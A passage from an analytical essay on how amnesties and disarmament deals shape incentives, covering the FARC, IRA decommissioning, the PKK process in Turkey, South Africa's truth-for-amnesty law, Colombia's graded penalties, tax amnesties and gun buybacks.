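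The promise of safety has been harder to keep. By late 2025 the UN had counted more than 450 former fighters killed since the agreement, or about one in thirty. That is roughly 370 killings per 100,000 former fighters a year, more than ten times Colombia's overall murder rate, partly because most former fighters are men living in violent rural areas. Investigators have blamed other armed groups, including guerrillas who rejected the agreement, for most of the murders they could explain. This is an important difference from the UP, whose killers often had help from the state, but a former fighter deciding whether he was right to disarm will care more about his risk of being killed than about who is responsible.

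Some FARC units never accepted the agreement. A commander known as Iván Mordisco broke away in 2016 and built one of the largest dissident groups. Iván Márquez, the FARC's former chief negotiator, took up arms again in August 2019 and accused the state of betrayal. He also had reason to fear extradition. In 2018 Colombia had arrested his ally Jesús Santrich at the request of the United States, which accused Santrich of conspiring to export cocaine after the agreement. The American prosecutors had made no promise themselves, like the federal prosecutors in New York who charged Ghislaine Maxwell.

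By 2025 the dissident groups together had several thousand members, many of whom had never belonged to the original FARC. The groups had moved into areas that the FARC left and the state was slow to occupy. But most of the people who disarmed in 2017 have stayed out of the war.

The FARC gave up its weapons within a year, but the government had 15 years to carry out its commitments, which include land reform and rural roads. The University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, which monitors the agreement, found that Colombia had completed only about a third of its commitments after eight years. In October 2025 the UN Security Council extended its mission in Colombia for a year but gave it fewer commitments to check.

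### Decommissioning in Northern Ireland

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had been fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland for about 25 years when it declared a ceasefire in August 1994. The British government wanted to know whether the ceasefire was permanent. In March 1995 it announced that the IRA would have to get rid of some weapons before its political wing, Sinn Féin, could join full negotiations. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay British, saw this as an obvious test of good faith, but the IRA saw it as a demand to surrender before talks had begun.

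An international panel led by George Mitchell, a former US senator, reported in January 1996 that the armed groups would not disarm before negotiations. It suggested that they disarm during the talks, in a way that implied "neither victory nor defeat." The following month the IRA ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands that killed two people. The demand that the IRA disarm first was not the only reason for the breakdown, but it had produced no weapons and had kept Sinn Féin out of the talks for 17 months. After the IRA renewed its ceasefire in July 1997, the new British government let Sinn Féin join the talks even though the IRA had not given up any weapons.

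The British and Irish governments called disarmament "decommissioning" and appointed an independent commission of foreigners to oversee it. John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general, led the commission, with colleagues from Finland and the United States. A 1997 British law protected people from prosecution for possessing weapons they were giving up. It also stopped the police from testing those weapons for evidence of past crimes, which removed a serious risk for anyone who had fired one.

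The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a government that unionists and Irish nationalists would share. The parties promised to use any influence they had to achieve disarmament within two years. During the same two years, the British and Irish governments would release prisoners who belonged to groups on ceasefire. Northern Ireland had released more than 400 by the summer of 2000, when the IRA had still not destroyed any weapons. The authorities could send individual prisoners back to jail if they returned to violence, so they kept some leverage over those they had released. But Britain could no longer press the IRA to disarm by withholding releases.

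Unionists objected to sharing power with a party that still had a private army. David Trimble, the leader of the largest unionist party, joined a government with Sinn Féin in December 1999 on the understanding that the IRA would then give up weapons. The IRA gave up none, and Britain suspended the government ten weeks later.

In May 2000 the IRA agreed to let outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps, a smaller step that got the process moving again. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had negotiated the end of apartheid for the African National Congress. They visited three times over the next year and confirmed that the weapons were still there and that nobody had used them. The IRA kept its weapons, but the inspectors now knew where some of them were. Walter had found that in earlier wars, both sides felt safer when each could keep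 weapons that the other could observe than when they were required to disarm.

The IRA destroyed its first weapons in October 2001, after Trimble resigned in protest at the delay. The September 11 attacks had also made American supporters less tolerant of armed groups, and Colombia had just arrested three Irish republicans on suspicion of training the FARC.

Two more rounds of decommissioning followed. In the second of these, in October 2003, de Chastelain watched the IRA dispose of a large quantity of weapons, but he had promised to keep the details secret and could say little about them at a press conference. Trimble had needed something to show his voters, and without it he put the wider deal on hold. The next month his party lost its lead among unionists to the party of Ian Paisley, who had opposed the Good Friday Agreement from the start.

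Paisley demanded photographs of the IRA's disarmament. The IRA offered to let a Protestant and a Catholic clergyman watch, but it refused to be photographed, and Paisley's remark that it should wear "sackcloth and ashes" made agreement harder. The talks failed in December 2004. Soon afterward, the police blamed the IRA for a £26 million bank robbery, and IRA members killed a Belfast man named Robert McCartney outside a pub. Both events reduced support for Sinn Féin in Dublin and Washington and made keeping the weapons much more damaging politically.

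In July 2005 the IRA ordered its members to end the armed campaign, and within days British troops began taking down watchtowers near the border. On September 26 de Chastelain announced that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use. The commission found that what it had seen matched estimates from the British and Irish security services. Nobody published an inventory or a photograph, but Harold Good, a former head of the Methodist Church in Ireland, and Alec Reid, a Catholic priest, had watched the process and vouched for it.

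The IRA therefore never handed a weapon to the British army or the police. It chose the day, destroyed its weapons in front of foreigners and clergymen, and left no picture that its enemies could publish as proof of defeat. The FARC likewise avoided handing its weapons to its enemy by giving them to the UN, and its agreement used a Spanish phrase for laying weapons down rather than handing them over. Governments give up little by accepting these arrangements if their aim is to get rid of the weapons.

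But secrecy made the result harder for ordinary unionists to believe, because they couldn't check the inventory and had to trust people who had. The clergymen helped because they came from both communities and had reputations to lose, though Paisley complained that the IRA had approved them. Many unionists probably found the IRA's behavior over the following months more convincing than the witnesses. Paisley himself formed a government with Sinn Féin in May 2007.

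No one could be certain that the IRA had disarmed completely. In 2015 a British government assessment concluded that the IRA's structure still existed in a much reduced form and that the group had access to some weapons but was committed to politics. The IRA also risked less by disarming than the guerrillas Walter describes. Its members could expect the protection of British courts and the attention of the Irish and American governments, and a small underground group can buy new rifles more easily than an army can reassemble. Because the IRA risked less, its disarmament was weaker evidence of its intentions.

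### The PKK and who goes first

Turkey is now trying to disarm the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in the order that failed in Northern Ireland. The PKK took up arms against the Turkish state in 1984, and the conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. In May 2025 the PKK announced that it would disarm and disband, after a call from its imprisoned founder, Abdullah Öcalan. Two months later a group of its fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq, where the PKK has its main bases.

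Turkey's parliament responded in August 2026 with a law on what would happen to the fighters, which passed by 468 votes to 88, according to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). The law lets lower-ranking members return to Turkey if they took no part in killings or other serious crimes, but it excludes Öcalan and the senior leaders. This is a weakness, because those leaders have to order the disarmament. The US Antitrust Division fixed a similar problem in 1993 by extending leniency to the executives who decide whether their company confesses.

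The fighters also have to wait for their reward. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), the law takes practical effect only after Turkey's security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and surrendered all its weapons and ammunition. The National Security Council must then confirm the finding. Even then, the state will only defer prosecutions, for five or ten years depending on the offense. If the PKK gave up nine tenths of its weapons, it would lose most of its ability to resist and still get nothing under the law.

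Turkish officials will also decide whether the PKK has complied. The board in charge includes the defense minister and the head of the intelligence service, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye forms four panels to oversee PKK disarmament* (2026). Turkish intelligence was to watch 72 PKK camps as the fighters emptied them, according to Kurdistan24's *Turkey to Monitor 72 PKK Camps as Disarmament Process Enters Implementation Phase* (2026). There is no equivalent of de Chastelain's commission or the UN mission in Colombia. Iraq is the closest to an outsider. The speaker of Turkey's parliament said its central government would start receiving the weapons in October, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *PKK set to surrender weapons to Iraq in October*.

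The PKK has made concessions that it can partly reverse. On October 8, 2026, its leadership said that its last fighters had left Turkey and that it had abandoned four positions in northern Iraq. But the fighters could return, and The Levant Files' *PKK Says Its Last Fighters Have Left Turkey* (2026) notes that the statement came with no independently verified count of fighters or weapons. The Kurdish movement wants Öcalan's freedom and enforceable political guarantees. Cemil Bayik, a PKK leader, objects that the law does not clearly connect giving up weapons with a move into democratic politics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms*.

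The government has its own reasons not to go first. Like the IRA, it can fear looking defeated. In 2009, during an earlier attempt at peace, 34 PKK members returned to Turkey through the Habur border crossing, and part of the public saw their welcome as a victory celebration. The Levant Files' *The High Political Price of Delayed Disarmament in Turkey* (2026) cites peace-process scholar Alpaslan Özerdem's argument that this badly damaged the government's policy.

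Al-Monitor's *How Turkey's PKK amnesty law entwines Kurds' hopes with Erdogan's ambitions* (2026) suggests that keeping the process alive could bring President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan the votes he needs for a third term. That gives him a reason to treat the Kurds well until he has those votes, but the PKK has to think about what he will do afterward.

At the end of November 2026 the process was stuck but had not clearly collapsed. The Levant Files' *Crisis Mode in the Kurdish Issue of Turkey?* (2026) summarizes Özerdem's view that the two sides lack both trust and an agreed goal. An opposition party had refused to nominate members to a parliamentary monitoring commission because the government had not carried out democratic reforms it had agreed to. Özerdem favors credible progress on disarmament and reform at the same time. Turkey could do this by granting relief to each camp as inspectors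 count its weapons, but the law as passed makes every fighter wait until all weapons are accounted for.

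## Amnesty in exchange for the truth in South Africa and Colombia

When a conflict ends, a government has to decide what to do about the crimes both sides committed. Many amnesties require only that people stop fighting, but South Africa's also required them to confess. Under apartheid, the system of white minority rule that ended in 1994, police officers had murdered and tortured the government's opponents and hidden the evidence. The new government wanted to find out what had happened, and the culprits knew the most about it.

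Factions in both the security forces and the liberation movement wanted complete indemnity, according to *Understanding amnesty in South Africa*, a page from SAHA, the country's independent history archive. The outgoing government secured part of this before it gave up power. The interim constitution of 1993 stated that "amnesty shall be granted" for political crimes, but left the next parliament to decide how.

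### The terms of the 1995 law

South Africa's parliament set the conditions for amnesty in the 1995 law that created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. People had to apply individually, for particular acts with a political objective, and disclose all the relevant facts about those acts. Organizations could not apply. The final deadline was September 30, 1997. Anyone who did not apply, or whose application failed, could still be prosecuted.

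South Africa's amnesty law covered acts from March 1960 onward. Parliament first set a cutoff of December 1993, so that nobody could count on amnesty for violence meant to disrupt the coming election. It later moved the cutoff to May 10, 1994, because many people who had continued the violence had since agreed to take part in democratic politics. The extension made peace easier but rewarded those who had ignored the first cutoff.

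The *Promotion of National Unity and Reconciliation Act* (1995) required the commission's Amnesty Committee to approve any applicant who met the conditions ("shall grant amnesty"). Amnesty ended all criminal and civil liability for the acts it covered, and a successful applicant in prison went free immediately.

The law also barred prosecutors from using what an applicant had disclosed, or any evidence they found because of it, even if the application failed. This made confessing much safer than it is under an American "queen for a day" letter, but made unsuccessful applicants harder to prosecute.

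### One application from filing to decision

A police officer who wanted amnesty for torturing a detainee filled in a form under oath, describing the act, the victim, his political objective, any orders he had received and any benefit he had gained. Staff checked the signature and date, and an analyst sorted the application. A panel of at least three committee members, including a judge, could refuse amnesty without a hearing if the act looked like an ordinary crime, or grant it without a hearing if the act was political but relatively minor. Amnesty for killing, abduction, torture or severe ill-treatment required a public hearing.

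The committee next investigated the case. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Report of the Amnesty Committee* says that the committee had at most 32 investigators for more than 14,000 incidents. The investigators collected court records and police files and looked for victims, sometimes on horseback. The committee then gave the officer, his victims and anyone he had implicated at least 14 days' notice of the hearing. The officer testified first, and the others could testify and could usually cross-examine him.

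Jeffrey Benzien, a security policeman from Cape Town, had his amnesty hearing in July 1997. One of the people he had tortured, Tony Yengeni, was by then a member of parliament. Yengeni asked him to demonstrate how he had suffocated prisoners with a wet bag, and Benzien did so in front of the cameras. He said he could not remember some other things his victims described, but the amnesty committee granted him amnesty in 1999.

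The committee interpreted "full disclosure" narrowly. An applicant had to describe his own part in the incident, everyone else's part, and any attempt to cover it up, but not other crimes. Critics complained that this let people confess to what investigators might discover anyway and keep quiet about the rest. The committee replied that the law required its interpretation, but called the criticism "serious and substantial."

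Panels compared each account with court records and the accounts of victims and accomplices. Old trial records were often of little use, because many applicants admitted they had lied in court. In some cases the applicant was the only living witness. Accomplices could also agree on a story beforehand. Sarkin, in *Has the Ability of Truth Commissions to Recommend Amnesty Been Effective*, quotes an investigator who found that one group's accounts "carefully interlocked" and sometimes used identical phrases.

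Panels were not bound by earlier decisions, and their treatment of doubtful accounts seems uneven. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reports that a panel refused amnesty to two men serving life sentences for killing two policemen and an informer, because contradictions in their application forms damaged their credibility. Most applicants had filled in their forms without a lawyer. Benzien, by contrast, received amnesty despite gaps in his memory.

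Applicants also had to admit an offense. Five policemen applied over the death of Steve Biko, a Black Consciousness leader who died in custody in 1977, but said he had hit his head during a scuffle. The committee did not believe them and refused amnesty. This requirement could be cruel to wrongly convicted people, because their quickest way out of prison was a false confession. After a massacre at Boipatong in 1992, convicted men who admitted guilt got amnesty and went home, while those who said they were innocent stayed in prison. The committee could only recommend that the president look at their cases.

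### Why the committee refused most applications

By November 2000, the committee had granted 849 of about 7,100 applications, and 302 decisions were still outstanding. These often-cited figures come from *Amnesty Hearings & Decisions*, a page from South Africa's Department of Justice. SAHA gives later totals.

| | November 2000 | Later totals |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 7,112 | 7,116 |
| Granted in full | 849 | 1,167 |
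| Granted in part | 54 | 145 |
| Refused | 5,392 | 5,143 |

(Refusals cannot have fallen as the committee finished its work, so the two sources must classify some cases differently.)

Most refusals went to people whose crimes had nothing to do with politics. About 65 percent of applications came from people in custody, who had little to lose by applying and might be released immediately. The committee decided 5,489 applications without a hearing. Sarkin estimates that about 4,500 applicants were prisoners with no political case, but the passage he cites gives only the share in custody, and some of those prisoners had real political cases.

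Applicants with a political case succeeded much more often than applicants overall, of whom about one in six received amnesty. Thirty members of the Northern Transvaal Security Branch, a police unit, applied for crimes that included 45 murders. According to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business*, they received amnesty in 120 instances and were refused in nine. Of 109 applicants aligned with the Inkatha Freedom Party, a Zulu nationalist movement, 57 percent succeeded and 38 percent failed, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Members of the Pan Africanist Congress, a smaller liberation movement, received amnesty for 93 percent of attacks on the security forces but only 59 percent of armed robberies, because robbers had to show that they had not kept the money for themselves.

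The committee did not always require applicants to describe specific acts. In November 1997 it gave amnesty to 37 members of the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that by then governed the country, who had accepted collective responsibility without naming any specific act. A court set these grants aside, and the committee later refused the leaders' applications because they had described no offense.

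### De Kock's conviction and Malan's acquittal

Amnesty is worth little to someone who does not expect to be prosecuted. Suppose an officer expects 20 years in prison if convicted, and thinks a public confession would be as bad for him as serving two years. Even if he is sure of getting amnesty, he should apply only if he thinks his chance of conviction is above 10 percent.

Two trials in 1996 gave officers evidence of how likely they were to be convicted. Eugene de Kock had commanded a police death squad based at Vlakplaas, a farm near Pretoria. A court convicted him in August and in October sentenced him to two life terms plus 212 years. Also in October, another court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defense minister, and his co-defendants over the killing of 13 people at KwaMakhutha in 1987. People who write about the commission often say that de Kock's conviction drove policemen to apply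 for amnesty and that Malan's acquittal kept soldiers from applying.

This account is consistent with the usual count, in which just under 300 members of the security forces applied for amnesty and only about 30 of them came from the military. But the police and the army differed in more than the results of these two trials, and those other differences may also help explain the gap.

The evidence for de Kock's influence is fairly good. The Apartheid Museum says that five members of the Northern Transvaal Security Branch, the first agents of the apartheid state to seek amnesty, "rushed to apply" to escape prosecution. They had good reason to fear it, because prosecutors in Pretoria were investigating police killings and de Kock's own men had testified against him. The museum dates their applications to 1997, but their hearings began in October 1996, before de Kock was sentenced, so the investigation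 probably influenced them more than his sentence did.

The claim about Malan is weaker. Sarkin argues that the acquittals showed the state could not win such cases even when it tried, and that prosecutors were visibly reluctant to bring more. He gives no figures, and he had earlier co-written a critique of the trial. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty* reports about 3,500 applications by December 6, 1996, so the total roughly doubled after the acquittal. But most applicants were prisoners, and the count does not separate soldiers from police.

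To test the claim, we would need to know whether soldiers had been applying before October 1996 and then stopped. They had other reasons not to apply. Much of the army's fighting had taken place in Angola and Namibia, where a South African amnesty offered no protection. The army also had no equivalent of de Kock, who named his superiors after his conviction. Malan's acquittal may have reassured soldiers who had already decided not to apply.

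### The AZAPO case and the views of victims

Amnesty prevented victims from suing the culprits or seeing them punished. The Azanian People's Organisation, a Black Consciousness group, challenged the law together with Biko's widow and relatives of other murdered activists. They argued that the interim constitution gave everyone the right to have a court settle their disputes.

The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge in *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic* (1996). Judge Ismail Mahomed accepted that amnesty limited this right, but held that the constitution itself allowed it. He reasoned that the evidence of most of these crimes was hidden or destroyed, so unless perpetrators had an incentive to confess, victims would probably get neither a conviction nor the truth. He also thought the negotiated transition might have failed without the promise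 of amnesty.

This reasoning is less convincing for the part of the law that stopped victims from suing the state. A policeman might stay silent if confessing could bankrupt him, but it is less clear that the risk of a lawsuit against his employer would keep him silent. The court answered that the country could choose to spend its limited money on reparations for many people instead of damages for the few who could prove a claim.

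Reparations were slow and small. Successful applicants received amnesty immediately, while victims had to wait for Parliament to act. The commission recommended annual payments of roughly 17,000 to 23,000 rand for six years. In 2003 the government decided on a single payment of 30,000 rand (about $4,000), less than a third of the lowest total the commission had recommended.

James Gibson (2002) tested what made amnesty seem fairer by giving a national sample of South Africans different versions of an invented case. Most thought amnesty unfair to the victims, but they objected less when the victim's family received compensation or a sincere apology, or had a chance to tell its story. Gibson's respondents were members of the public, and few had been in the family's position. David Backer (2010) interviewed victims around Cape Town in 2002 and 2003 and again in 2008, and found that their support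 for amnesty had fallen after they had seen how much compensation the government paid and how few people it prosecuted.

Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch's *Truth and Justice* (2003) opposed amnesty for such crimes in principle but valued what the hearings had revealed. In one case, a court had convicted the wrong men of a 1993 shooting at Eikenhof after the police obtained false confessions. The truth emerged when a member of another armed group applied for amnesty, and the application helped to free them.

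### The cases that prosecutors did not pursue

By most accounts, the commission passed about 300 cases to the National Prosecuting Authority, though SAHA says 800. Few led to trials. In 2007 Adriaan Vlok, a former police minister, and four policemen pleaded guilty to trying to poison the activist Frank Chikane, and received suspended sentences. Prosecutors decided not to charge the officers in the Biko case.

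South Africa kept its promise to people who confessed but did not carry out its threat to prosecute those who stayed away. A policeman who told the truth on television lost his reputation, while a colleague who said nothing usually kept his reputation and his freedom. By 2003 there was talk of another amnesty for former soldiers, although they had already had a chance to cooperate.

Hidden evidence and a shortage of investigators explain some of the failure. But Vusi Pikoli, who led the prosecuting authority from 2005 to 2007, said politicians had interfered. Anton Ackermann, who headed the unit responsible for these cases, said he was told in 2004 to halt planned arrests in the Chikane case. A suspected motive is fear that prosecuting apartheid officials would have led to demands to prosecute ANC members.

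In January 2025 a group of survivors and victims' families sued the government, and that May President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether anyone had blocked the cases. Sisi Khampepe, a retired judge who had served on the Amnesty Committee, leads it. In August 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed an attempt by former presidents Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma to remove her (Thamm, 2026, *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*).

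The politicians who have testified deny interfering. Mbeki blamed the prosecutors and denied holding secret talks with apartheid-era generals (Thamm, *‘Bodyguard of lies’*, 2026). Brigitte Mabandla, justice minister from 2004, denied telling a senior prosecutor to stop (Thamm, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*, 2026).

allAfrica's *'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions* (2026) reports testimony from Lukhanyo Calata, whose father was murdered by security police in 1985. Calata said that a deputy justice minister, John Jeffery, told him in 2017 that the lack of prosecutions was part of a "negotiated settlement" from the early 1990s. Jeffery denies claiming that the ANC made such a compromise.

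The inquiry has not yet made final findings. Ramaphosa has extended it three times, and its report is now due by May 31, 2027, according to SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026). Prosecutors have meanwhile revived a few cases. In July 2025 a court sentenced Johan Marais, a former policeman, to 15 years for murdering a student leader in 1987.

### Colombia's graded penalties

South Africa's committee could only grant or refuse amnesty. Colombia's peace agreement with the FARC created a court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, that can also offer lighter penalties. It began work in 2018 and tries both former guerrillas and members of the security forces. Guerrillas could get amnesty for rebellion, but not for war crimes or crimes against humanity. For those crimes, the penalty depends on when and how fully a person admits responsibility.

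| Admission | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| Early and full | 5 to 8 years of work to repair the harm, with restricted movement but no prison |
| Late, but before judgment | 5 to 8 years in prison |
| None, followed by conviction | 15 to 20 years in prison |

Suppose a former commander thinks that eight years of restrictions would be as bad as two years in prison, and that a conviction after denying everything would bring 17.5 years. He is better off admitting responsibility early if he puts the chance of conviction above about 11 percent. If he misses that opportunity, a late admission would bring about 6.5 years, which is better than fighting the case only if the chance of conviction is above 37 percent. The middle tier, for late admissions, gives prosecutors something to offer a person who sees the evidence growing, but it also makes waiting less risky, so some people may hold back to see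 how strong the evidence is.

In September 2025 the court issued its first sentences. Seven former FARC leaders, including its last commander, Rodrigo Londoño, received eight years of restrictions and reparative work for a policy of kidnapping that had more than 21,000 victims. Their projects include searching for missing people and helping to clear landmines. Two days later the court sentenced 12 former soldiers from the La Popa battalion to up to eight years for their part in 135 killings. Soldiers had murdered civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat, at a time when the army rewarded units for high body counts. Publio Hernán Mejía, a former commander of the battalion, denied responsibility and so risked as many as 20 years in prison.

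Many victims of kidnapping considered the FARC sentences far too light. Some FARC leaders had sat in the Senate while the court considered their case, and none of them would go to prison for holding people in the jungle for years. Right-wing politicians have long made the same complaint.

Former FARC leaders complain that the court has gone beyond the agreement. They had expected it to concentrate on the people most responsible and settle everyone else's legal position quickly, but it charged mid-level commanders and opened new cases. The leaders accepted responsibility for the kidnappings in 2021 and waited four more years for their sentences. Some retired officers object to appearing before the same court as the guerrillas they fought.

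## Repeated amnesties for tax evaders, gun owners and deserters

South Africa's amnesty had a final deadline, yet within six years people were discussing another amnesty. Governments offer some kinds of amnesty repeatedly, and people who have seen several come to expect the next. This expectation creates moral hazard because it can change what people do years before the government offers anything.

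### How an expected amnesty changes conduct

Suppose a shopkeeper owes 100 in tax. If she hides the income, the tax office has a 40 percent chance of finding out and making her pay 300. Evasion therefore costs her 120 on average, which is 20 more than paying the tax.

Suppose she believes there is an 80 percent chance of an amnesty in three years, before anyone checks her accounts, and that it will charge only the original 100. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, paying 100 in three years costs her the equivalent of 79.4 today. Evasion then costs 0.8 × 79.4 + 0.2 × 120, or about 87.5, so she does better by cheating, as she would whenever she puts the chance of an amnesty above about 49 percent. She has to decide before she knows whether the amnesty will happen, so the government can lose revenue even if it never holds one.

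The result depends on what the amnesty charges:

| Terms she expects | Average cost of evading |
|---|---|
| No amnesty | 120 |
| 80% chance, tax only | 87.5 |
| 80% chance, tax and 8% interest | 104 |
| 80% chance, tax, a 20% penalty and interest on both | 120 |

Charging interest is enough to make honesty cheaper than evasion again, and the 20 percent penalty restores the full deterrent. But with the penalty, the evader gains nothing on average by coming forward unless she now thinks she is more likely to be caught. If she puts the chance at 50 percent, hiding costs her 150 on average, and coming forward saves her money. An amnesty that charges a penalty therefore works best when enforcement is getting tougher.

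An amnesty can also make people more honest. Leonard and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy*, point out that someone who has cheated for years may keep cheating because an accurate return would raise questions about past returns. Forgiving the old debts removes that obstacle. But they also worried that forgiving evasion would make it seem less wrong. Fewer than one in a hundred American taxpayers then faced an audit, so many must have paid because they thought it was right.

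### What tax amnesties collect

Massachusetts ran the tax amnesty that became a model for other American states. From October 1983 to January 1984, it waived penalties for people who filed their missing returns and paid what they owed with interest. The state had first increased its penalties and publicized its seizures of evaders' assets. It announced the amnesty only one day in advance, so people had almost no time to delay paying in order to use it, and it promised never to repeat the offer. The state received 52,000 applications and $85 million, when officials had expected at most $20 million. The program cost only $2 million to run.

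The state estimated that people also paid $480 million more in tax voluntarily over two years. Leonard and Zeckhauser treat that estimate cautiously because nobody knows what people would have paid otherwise. They also found that states with amnesties in 1984 and 1985 went from slower to faster revenue growth than other states. But some of those states may have held amnesties because they were short of money, and their revenues might have recovered anyway. Many also stepped up enforcement at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of forgiveness.

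Leonard and Zeckhauser doubted that a state could commit to holding only one amnesty, because the reasons for the first would still apply later. The politicians who hold an amnesty also spend the money it raises, while their successors deal with the evasion it encourages. By 2015, 46 states and the District of Columbia had held at least one amnesty, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Several had advertised theirs as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, and Mondaq quotes an official who called a repeat "a second once-in-a-lifetime opportunity." Massachusetts held further amnesties in 2002, 2014, 2016 and 2024, among other years.

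States have held fewer tax amnesties in the 2020s, which an official quoted by Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) attributes mainly to healthier budgets. If so, tax evaders can estimate how likely another amnesty is by following their state's finances.

*Tax Amnesties* (Le Borgne and Baer 2008), an International Monetary Fund study, reviewed theory, statistical studies and experience in several countries and US states. It concluded that the costs of amnesties often exceed the benefits and that successful amnesties are the exception. The most successful ones relied on improving the tax office's ability to enforce the law.

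Research on repeated amnesties mostly supports this view. Luitel and Sobel (2007), whose work Erdogdu (2022) summarizes, found that American states raised less short-term revenue from each repeat amnesty. Companies based in states that granted an amnesty also became more aggressive than companies elsewhere in reducing their state income tax, and the effect grew with each repetition.

*Tax evasion and tax amnesties in regional taxation* examined unpaid car tax in Tuscany, Italy. A series of national amnesties between 2016 and 2019 recovered only 1.6 percent of it. Drivers who had used an amnesty and then evaded the tax again were more likely to default on the debt than evaders who had never used one. They may have been waiting for another amnesty, though people who use amnesties may also be worse payers to begin with.

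Evidence from Argentina is less discouraging. *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties* found that regular amnesties in the province of Tucumán brought payments forward but left long-term revenue unchanged. Its author, Sanchez Villalba, had expected them to reduce revenue. In one Argentine municipality, compliance with property tax rose by about 2 percentage points relative to neighboring municipalities after an amnesty. Most of the lasting improvement came from people who signed up for a payment plan, which kept them in regular contact with the tax office.

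Argentina's 2024 national amnesty was unusually generous. According to Diario de Los Andes, people paid nothing on assets worth less than $100,000, or on any amount they kept in the local financial system until the end of 2025. The first stage was due to end on September 30. The government extended it to the end of October and then to November 8, La Voz reports. It later gave people who had already declared funds until December 6 to finish the process, which Noticias del 6 (2024) counted as the third extension.

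By the end of the year Argentines had declared assets worth $32.2 billion, of which $22.2 billion was in special bank and brokerage accounts, according to El Cronista. An earlier amnesty in 2016 and 2017, when foreign banks were about to start sharing customers' details with Argentina, had drawn declarations of about $117 billion. Many Argentines had hidden their savings from inflation and bank freezes as well as from the tax office, so the government may have cared more about getting dollars into the banks than about deterring evasion. In May 2025 it loosened reporting rules to make undeclared savings easier to spend, which rewarded those who had ignored the amnesty.

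### Disclosure at a price

Some tax authorities let evaders come forward at any time but always charge them for it. In Germany, evaders who confess completely before investigators arrive can avoid prosecution. Since 2015, anyone who evaded more than €25,000 has had to pay a surcharge of 10 to 20 percent as well as interest. Evaders gain nothing by waiting for a better offer, because the statute already sets the terms.

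The IRS raised the penalty each time it repeated its amnesty for offshore tax evaders. After UBS agreed in 2009 to identify some of its American clients, the IRS offered not to prosecute people with secret foreign accounts if they paid their back taxes, interest and a penalty of 20 percent of the accounts' highest value. It repeated the offer in 2011 at 25 percent, and in 2012 at 27.5 percent with no fixed closing date. An evader whose accounts peaked at $1 million therefore paid an extra $75,000 in penalties by waiting from 2009 to 2012.

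By 2018 about 56,000 people had come forward and paid $11.1 billion. The number coming forward each year had fallen from 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017, partly because the IRS had opened a cheaper route for people who had not deliberately failed to report. The IRS then ended the program but kept a more expensive way for deliberate evaders to confess. Both the IRS and Massachusetts made their offers just as they became better at catching people, but only the IRS could repeat its offer without rewarding those who had waited.

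### Gun amnesties

A government that holds a gun amnesty mainly wants the guns. Philadelphia's library similarly wanted its books back in 1983, when it waived fines for a week and recovered more than 160,000 books that it would probably never have seen again. Both kinds of amnesty carry some moral hazard, since a borrower may keep a book longer if she expects the fine to be waived. But hiding an illegal gun does not bring its owner more money each year, as hiding taxable income does. Leonard and Zeckhauser count possession of newly banned handguns among the one-off offenses that are easier to forgive than tax evasion.

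Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. It bought back about 650,000 guns over the following year. Owners had a deadline, after which keeping a banned gun was a crime. Gun deaths fell faster afterward, but they had already been falling, so researchers still disagree about how much the buyback contributed.

Two decades later many illegal guns were still in circulation, and Australians handed in about 57,000 firearms during a three-month amnesty in 2017. In July 2021 the country made its amnesty permanent. Anyone can now take an unregistered gun to a police station or participating dealer anonymously. A permanent amnesty has no deadline to make owners act quickly, but it lets someone who finds a rifle while clearing out a dead parent's house hand it in at any time. It pays nothing, so owners cannot bargain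 over the price.

Repeating an amnesty is riskier when it pays people to take part. In 2022 a man said he had collected $21,000 in gift cards at a buyback in New York State for gun parts he had made on a 3D printer. Even without fraud, an owner who expects to be paid next year has a reason to keep the gun until then.

Australia is buying guns again after the attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in December 2025. The attackers had obtained their guns legally, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns*. New South Wales therefore limited most license holders to four guns, and its buyback began on November 2, 2026. Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026) reports that the new restrictions affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 license holders. Owners receive between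 A$450 and A$1,000 for most guns, so buying all 274,000 at those rates would cost between A$123 million and A$274 million.

The gun buyback that followed the Bondi Beach attack is closer to a compulsory purchase than to an amnesty, because the owners had broken no law. They have little to gain by refusing, since the state registers guns and knows who holds them. Owners may be paid up to A$10,000 for a valuable gun, but only from early 2027, which gives them a reason to wait. The federal government has proposed a national scheme, but most other states and territories have opposed it or not committed to it. The Australian Capital Territory, which has 23,000 guns, agreed in August 2026 to take part, according to CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026).

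### Deserters from Lincoln's army and Ukraine's

Leonard and Zeckhauser thought governments almost never give a general amnesty for desertion under fire, because the deserter endangers particular comrades. But an army short of soldiers may decide it needs deserters back more than it needs to punish them.

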